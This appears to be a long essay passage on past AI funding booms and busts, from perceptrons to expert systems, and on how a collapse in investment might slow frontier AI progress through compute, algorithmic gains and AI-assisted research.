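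- Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried to train networks with several layers and failed. Around 1965 it turned to adaptive filters, which use the same learning rule and later became standard in modems.
- The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money in about 1966. It hired a former student of Minsky's to teach it Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and started building a robot.
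- Rosenblatt carried on at Cornell University until he died in 1971, but couldn't get the money for a large new machine.

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* probably did more to prolong the decline of neural network research than to cause it. Minsky had been making many of its arguments since the late 1950s, and Charles Rosen of SRI complained that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". The book also discouraged people from coming back to neural networks, although it proved little about networks with several layers and offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to them would be "sterile". Olazaran thinks Minsky and Papert's side won because it had more powerful allies, not because the evidence settled the matter. Widrow's explanation is simpler. He said his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

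Symbolic AI also had a much richer backer in ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. A former official at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, recalled that his office had $40,000–50,000 to offer when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. A colleague at Cornell, however, remembered Rosenblatt receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at his peak. Another former official doubted that more money would have helped, because the hardware of the time wasn't good enough.

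Neural networks therefore lost out while AI funding as a whole was growing quickly. SRI's researchers moved to the method that had the money. The episode is good evidence that a boom can crowd out a rival method, but it provides little evidence about what happens to the rival in a bust.

### The cuts of the 1970s

The next cuts fell on symbolic AI. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. The council had provided much of the funding for the country's leading AI centre, at Edinburgh University, whose senior members had fallen out with one another. Lighthill spent 39 days on the review and charged £491.40. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council gave him guidance on the direction of the review before he started. Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, and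 says that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory.

Lighthill's 1973 report supported work on automation and on using computers to study the brain, but opposed the attempt to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Howe (2007) writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. Howe, who led Edinburgh's AI department for most of that time, gives no figure for the lost grants, but the department had only four academic staff when funding returned in 1983. One of its founders had left for Bristol before the report, and another went to Sussex afterwards. Michie got a separate unit, and two other researchers moved to computer science in 1979.

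In 1982 Lighthill wrote that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He was defending his own work, but the small department did achieve a good deal. One of its researchers, David Warren, developed a version of the logic programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new kind of computer.

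The Japanese project in turn helped persuade Britain to fund AI again. The government's Alvey programme began in 1983, and Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. Howe lists four areas where its research grew: robotics, expert systems and related software, mathematical reasoning, and language. Neural networks weren't among them. After a ten-year gap, British funding for AI went mostly to symbolic methods.

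In 1973, Congress barred ARPA from funding research with no direct military use. A similar rule in the Pentagon's 1970 budget had already hurt Rosenblatt, whose money "melted like summer snow", a Cornell colleague said. But the 1973 rule mainly affected a few elite laboratories, because only they had ever received ARPA's big, informal contracts.

Haigh doubts that AI as a whole had a winter in the 1970s. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery roughly doubled its membership between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so membership could have grown even if funding fell, but the growth suggests that the cuts didn't drive people out of the field.

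Some people moved to another kind of symbolic AI that had funding. When ARPA stopped paying for SRI's robot, Peter Hart turned to expert systems. In 1983 he and Richard Duda, who had worked on SRI's neural networks twenty years earlier, started a company to sell expert systems.

### Expert systems and the real winter

An expert system applies rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. The most famous, XCON, worked out how to configure each computer ordered from the manufacturer DEC. It began with 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. Fear of Japan also led the American government to spend heavily (Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM). In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

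Expert systems were unreliable outside their narrow subjects and expensive to keep up to date. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its own, and few of the companies that had bought expert system software could afford a similar staff. Some of the software ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for the Lisp language. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had many more customers and soon overtook them.

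In 1983 ARPA, by then called DARPA, started a large programme to put AI into military systems. At the end of 1987 it abandoned the programme's flagship project, a self-driving vehicle, and redirected its computer research towards high-performance computing. The new goal was faster numerical calculation, so this money left AI instead of moving to a rival AI method.

Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. Haigh says the change was abrupt in industry because sales slumped and investors stopped funding start-ups. But some companies and users carried on. The four best-known expert system companies that Senator lists all survived until at least 1998. At a conference for AI systems in actual use, papers with "expert" in their titles rose from 6 of 30 in 1989 to 8 of 21 in 1991. Researchers had already dropped expert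 systems from the titles of papers at the main American AI conference. Rules became an ordinary feature of databases such as Oracle's, and companies started calling them "business logic".

In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale imagined an AI winter in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Many people later did, which makes it hard to tell how much AI work really stopped.

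### The best case for redirection

AI became more varied after this bust. In Haigh's account, researchers lost faith in the dominant methods, which made room for new ones. By the early 2010s the field had about a dozen specialised conferences, up from two general ones.

The first ideas to benefit weren't the ones that mattered most later. Case-based reasoning, which solves a problem by adapting the solution to an earlier one, dominated the main American conference in 1990. Other researchers worked on genetic algorithms, which repeatedly recombine the best solutions found so far, or on artificial life, which simulated evolving organisms and faded as a unifying field. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students founded a company that sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners.

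Statistical learning had far more influence. IBM had been developing it for speech recognition since the 1970s, hoping to find a new use for its mainframes. Its researchers counted how often one word followed another in a large body of text and used those counts, rather than hand-written grammar rules, to choose between words that sounded alike. If two words fit a sound equally well, but one follows the previous word 30 times as often, the system rates it 30 times as likely.

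IBM's statistical method for recognising speech needed a lot of text. The company found 100 million words in legal documents it had made machine-readable while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied the same approach to machine translation, a field that had lost its American funding after a damning official report in 1966. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream research on parsing language.

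Judea Pearl of the University of California brought probability to reasoning as well. His Bayesian networks link beliefs to evidence and update those beliefs as new data arrive. Pearl had been an expert on search, a standard topic in symbolic AI, but by the mid-1980s he was working on these networks, and he published his main book on them in 1988. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says that leading people from both the symbolic and the neural network camps adopted probability "within just a few years".

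This is the best historical evidence for the hopeful view of a bust, but it mostly concerns researchers. They changed methods quickly once they lost faith in the old ones, and many could do so without changing jobs. Haigh found no sign that established AI professors left for other areas of computer science in large numbers, though grants became harder to get and students had fewer openings.

Throughout the expert systems boom, IBM paid for its speech research with profits from another business and did not call the work AI. Both IBM's method and Pearl's were well under way before the bust. Cheaper computers would probably have helped statistical methods win anyway, but disappointment with expert systems may have made researchers more willing to consider them. Funders also helped by favouring specific problems, such as language and images, over general approaches to AI, because it is easier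 to show that a new method works better when everyone is working on the same narrow task.

### Neural networks come back twice

Neural networks also revived in the 1980s, when researchers found a practical way to train several layers, called backpropagation. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented it in a famous 1986 paper. A meeting on neural networks in 1985 had 60 participants, and its successor in 1986 had 160. The first large conference, in 1987, attracted 1,500, and the 1988 conference had 2,200.

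Neural network research started growing too early for the bust to have caused the growth, since attendance at general AI conferences was still at its peak in 1986. Most of the newcomers did not come from failed expert system projects either. Olazaran cites a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers in which 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from physical science, and only 18% from computer science, the field where people leaving symbolic AI were most likely to have worked.

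DARPA's response shows how a bust can also hurt the rival method. A study for the agency proposed a neural network programme of $390 million over eight years, or about $49 million a year, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year. A trade journalist attributed this caution to the $500 million DARPA had already spent on AI over the previous decade. Japan may have been more willing to switch. As the Fifth Generation project neared its end in 1991, Olazaran reported that people expected its successor to include neural networks.

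The excitement faded, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence. Yann LeCun and others at Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used their system. Neural network researchers struggled to overcome their rivals' scepticism, so most went to their own conferences and called their work machine learning.

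In 2009 Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech recognition system that a large company had been developing for more than ten years. AlexNet won its image-recognition contest in 2012, 26 years after the backpropagation paper. During those 26 years, neural networks depended on university posts, a telephone company's laboratory and a few customers with narrow problems. Researchers finally got cheap computing power from graphics chips made for video games, not from anything left over from a failed AI industry.

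This history makes a good case for patient funding, but the case is easy to overstate. We remember neural networks because they eventually worked. The former naval research official who had known Rosenblatt's work said he had often heard scientists insist they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. Most of them were presumably wrong, and a funder in 1975 couldn't easily have known which ones to believe.

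Small grants reduce the harm done by that ignorance. A $50,000 grant in the mid-1960s was worth roughly $500,000 in today's money. A funder could give that much to each of 100 unusual AI projects for about $50 million, or 0.1% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Grants of that size wouldn't pay to test an idea at the scale of today's best models, but they could keep research on it going until somebody else was ready to pay for that test.

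### Then and now

Senator compares the $1 billion of 1985 with $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. Even after inflation, that is nearly 90 times as much, though the two figures probably don't cover the same kinds of spending. The earlier booms relied on a few public agencies, so one official's change of mind could decide whether work on a method continued. No single investor has that much power over AI now.

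Customers may matter more than size. Few people used expert systems, and many of those who did found them a burden, so researchers lost little by trying something else. In the survey that Senator cites, 78% of organisations were using AI for at least one purpose by 2024, so labs whose customers stayed would lose much more by abandoning language models. The precedents therefore probably make a change of method look easier than it would be in a bust caused by debt or high interest rates. They are more relevant to a bust in which customers give up on language models, as companies gave up on expert systems.

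Rival methods could benefit more from cheap hardware this time. Lisp machines were built for symbolic AI, so a cheap one was of little use for training a neural network. Most of today's alternatives to language models, including world models and reinforcement learning from scratch, are also neural networks and can run on the same chips. A bust that made those chips cheap would help such projects, as long as they could still pay their staff.

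## How much slower spending would slow AI progress

If investors stopped funding frontier labs, the labs' existing models would keep working, but progress on new ones would depend on which spending the labs cut and how far better methods could make up for the missing compute.

### What a lab would cut

Four kinds of spending affect a lab's progress: large training runs, experiments, running models for customers, and staff.

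A lab with less money could protect its next model by cutting experiments, which use most of its research compute. In one calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker follow an Epoch AI estimate and assume that training takes a tenth of a lab's research compute and experiments take the rest. If OpenAI's research compute costs about $25 billion this year, that means $2.5 billion for training and $22.5 billion for experiments. If OpenAI lost half of this budget, it could still pay for the full training run and have $10 billion left for experiments. Later models would suffer, because the lab would have tested fewer ideas to use in them.

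Running models for customers brings in money, so a lab short of cash would probably protect that too. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that Google Cloud always gives up some short-term revenue to leave enough compute for frontier research, as 龙 reports in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*. In a bust, shareholders might want those chips rented out instead. But Pichai also said every company wishes it had twice the compute it had planned for. If a bust drove some cloud customers away, Google could use the idle chips for research at little extra cost.

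Staff would be the hardest expense to cut without losing knowledge. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so the company could save money by freezing hiring before it laid anyone off.

Compute keeps getting cheaper, which partly offsets a cut in spending. By Feeley's figures, H100 rents fell by about a third a year, so a flat budget bought about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. At that rate, a lab that halved its budget would be back to its old amount of compute in about 20 months. But if its compute had been growing fourfold a year before the cut, continued growth at that pace would have given it about ten times as much by then.

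### Compute and methods

Researchers often measure better methods in units of compute. If a new training technique gets the same result from half the compute, it is worth as much as doubling the compute. Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers", according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The two combine as:

effective compute = A × C

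C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better methods. Because they multiply, their growth rates add.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Whitfill and his colleagues estimate that better methods multiply effective compute by a further 3.5 times a year. If training compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows 14-fold, and training compute accounts for 53% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. But the 95% confidence interval for the gain from methods runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, so the share due to methods could be between about a third and nearly three-quarters.

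It would be tempting to conclude that progress would continue at about half speed if compute stopped growing. That is too hopeful, because researchers need compute to test whether new methods work at scale. The 2025 paper uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives:

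growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Methods can therefore keep improving at a steady rate only while experiments keep getting bigger or more numerous. If experiments stayed the same in size and number, methods would still improve, but more and more slowly.

This version leaves out researchers. An appendix adds them, using estimates for OpenAI that give researchers about two-thirds of the weight in finding new methods and experiments one-third. With researchers included, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still grows at half its old rate and the number of staff was never growing very fast. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, and the lab stopped hiring in addition to halving that growth, the slowdown would be about 57% under the same estimates.

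Labs might also respond to a shortage by looking harder for efficient methods. Pichai thinks some constraint is good for researchers because it pushes them towards better and more memory-efficient algorithms. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow progress "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. In a bust, though, labs might have no money for that extra investment.

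Compute and methods are also harder to separate in practice than in the equations, because a new method can be partly a new way to spend money on compute. Epoch AI notes that when reasoning models appeared, labs did more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and each answer used more compute, all within a few months.

### Delays in the 2025 forecast

Whitfill and his colleagues tested their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. The rise slowed slightly at the highest levels of compute, which may mean that extra compute brings diminishing gains, though two families are a small sample.

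For the forecast, they took OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030. Compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. They compared the result with a simple extension of the old seven-month doubling time:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at a 50% success rate | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at a 50% success rate | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
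| One-month tasks at an 80% success rate | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50%, with diminishing gains from compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. Compute keeps growing throughout this scenario, so a bust that shrank budgets could cause longer delays.

These dates are already obsolete, however. By November 2026, before the projected slowdown had started, the best models could finish tasks about a working week long.

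We can redo the calculation starting from 40 hours. METR counts a month as about 167 working hours, which is roughly two doublings more. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in about seven months, or in 15 if the growth rate halved now. In May, the time horizon at an 80% success rate was about an eighth as long as at 50%. If that ratio still holds, reaching 80% takes three more doublings, so it is about 18 months away, or 36 if the growth rate halves. Halving the growth rate would then delay one-month tasks by about seven months at 50% and a year and a half at 80%, instead of four and seven years.

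These shorter delays still assume that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. The paper derived its rule from steady trends in both, but time horizons have since grown faster. Either compute grew faster too or something else contributed, so the assumption is now harder to believe.

### If compute growth halves

Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year, which means doubling every six months. If its growth rate halves, compute doubles every year instead, and a model that needs 64 times today's compute would arrive in six years instead of three.

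Better methods could shorten that delay, depending on how much the same cut slows their improvement. If growth in effective compute falls by a fraction s, a level that was T years away arrives T × s/(1 - s) years late. The table's baseline is compute growing fourfold a year and methods improving 3.5-fold a year. The middle row uses the paper's 45%.

| When compute growth halves, methods... | Overall growth falls by | Delay if 1 year away | If 3 years away | If 5 years away |
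|---|---|---|---|---|
| improve as fast as before | 26% | 4 months | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| slow down less than compute does | 45% | 10 months | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| slow down by half too | 50% | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |

A short shock would delay AI much less than a lasting slowdown. If a lab lost half its compute overnight but then went back to growing fourfold a year, it would stay six months behind its old path. If its growth halved instead, it would fall further behind every year. So a deep bust followed by a quick recovery could delay AI less than a mild one that left investors cautious for a decade.

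### Would the largest systems shrink only threefold?

One commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* thinks a bust would slow AI progress only to a limited extent. Without a bust, the commenter expects the models of about 2031 to use 200–400 times as much training compute as the best models on sale at the end of 2025. A bust might cut that to as little as a third, or roughly 70–130 times.

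The reasoning is that the survivors could finish other companies' sites and fund a smaller programme from ordinary revenue. The commenter called revenue of $50 billion a year for the leading lab by 2030 a "very conservative estimate". Anthropic was already earning at a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

Revenue has been growing fast enough to pay for a good deal of new compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's sales then stalled in the autumn, and Anthropic's growth slowed. Still, in the first half of the year Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on research computing and infrastructure and had cash left over.

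OpenAI would have to cut much more. It spent about $2.35 for each dollar it earned in the third quarter, so it would have to cut its spending by 57% to live within its revenue. Its compute budget has been roughly tripling each year, so if it cut everything in proportion, compute spending would return to about where it was nine months earlier. The bigger loss would come afterwards, because compute could then grow only as fast as sales.

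Whitfill and his colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so a threefold cut in compute would mean a time horizon about a third as long. That is a loss of 1.6 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the old seven-month doubling time and less than six months at the recent one. But the commenter also expects training compute after about 2031 to grow little faster than chips get cheaper. If compute then grew 40% a year, making up a threefold shortfall would take more than three years.

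The factor of three is a rough guess about the largest systems at whichever company does best. Research across the industry could shrink by more if several labs closed and their experiments ended.

Long construction times would soften the effects of a bust at first but prolong them later. Edelman and Ho argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that compute growth will slow because larger projects have longer lead times. In a bust, data centers ordered years earlier could keep opening for a while, particularly where contracts are hard to cancel. But if companies stopped ordering new ones, fewer would open a few years later, perhaps after investors had regained their confidence.

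### AI's part in its own development

All these estimates would change if AI systems did much of the research themselves. METR's 2025 paper predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation so far. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on compute, staffing and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

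The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who wasn't involved in METR's study, estimates that for AI progress to double in speed, researchers must be working very roughly ten times as fast. If compute and methods each contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total while compute still contributed one would require three units from methods. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding methods, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's estimate also allows for uncertainty in the speed-up and for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's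 staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic was just late in getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. That delay would explain why the estimate drops when other labs are included, and METR itself thinks factors other than AI help probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation either, because a lab can adopt a better method without its total compute growing any faster. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are redacted, so outsiders can't settle the question.

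Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI's help increased after October, or if it was large but researchers still had to wait for other things, such as experiments to finish. However, an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Kavukcuoglu has a product to promote.

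If Google's October account is right, a funding cut would slow its progress directly, as in the tables above. If METR is right about Anthropic, Anthropic's progress could slow without falling below its pace before October 2025. If that earlier pace is one unit, the current pace is two, of which AI help contributes 0.8 and everything else 1.2. A bust that halved everything else but left AI help unchanged would reduce the pace to 1.4, still faster than before October 2025. If AI help halved too, the pace would return to one.

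Losing compute would probably reduce a lab's AI labour as well as its experiments, because both run on the same chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, halving a lab's compute would slow discovery by 29% if humans did the research, since their labour would be unchanged, and by about 50% if AI did most of it. A funding cut could therefore slow a lab that relies on AI researchers more than one that relies on people.

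The cost of AI labour is already large enough for OpenAI to track. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats its internal use of AI agents as an input to research and compares it with the cost of human labour. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much compute on their own models as ordinary users do. The figure is loose, but it suggests how much compute a lab might have to give up if spending slowed.

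A lab could keep accelerating on a fixed budget if its AI systems were good enough at research to find ways of running AI with much less compute. The lab could then do more research on the same chips and use it to find further savings. Whitfill and his colleagues explicitly exclude this scenario, called a software-only singularity, from their model. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR studied a company whose compute was growing fast, so its finding doesn't show how well AI systems would do research with less compute. Pichai thinks AI development is still a joint effort between agents and people, and a long way from running by itself.

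### Forecasts that take the money for granted

Transformer noted during an earlier scare about a crash that almost no forecasts of AGI allow for a slowdown in investment. It said a crash would probably delay AGI, unless wealthy companies used the cheap compute to speed up their own research.

The forecasts with the shortest timelines extrapolate recent trends in the most obvious way. Cotra writes that naively extending Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. Both extend trends from a period when Anthropic's budget was growing enormously, so they assume in effect that it will keep growing.

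Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which also happened while investment was soaring. If growth in compute halved at the start of 2027, a 2030 forecast would move to between 2031 and 2033, based on the earlier table.

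Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That median can't sensibly be based on compute growing fourfold a year until then, because 13 more years of such growth would multiply it 67 million times. A bust in 2027 would do less to change a forecast that already includes slower growth in the 2030s, but the 20% chance before 2029 probably depends on labs still having plenty of money for the next two years.
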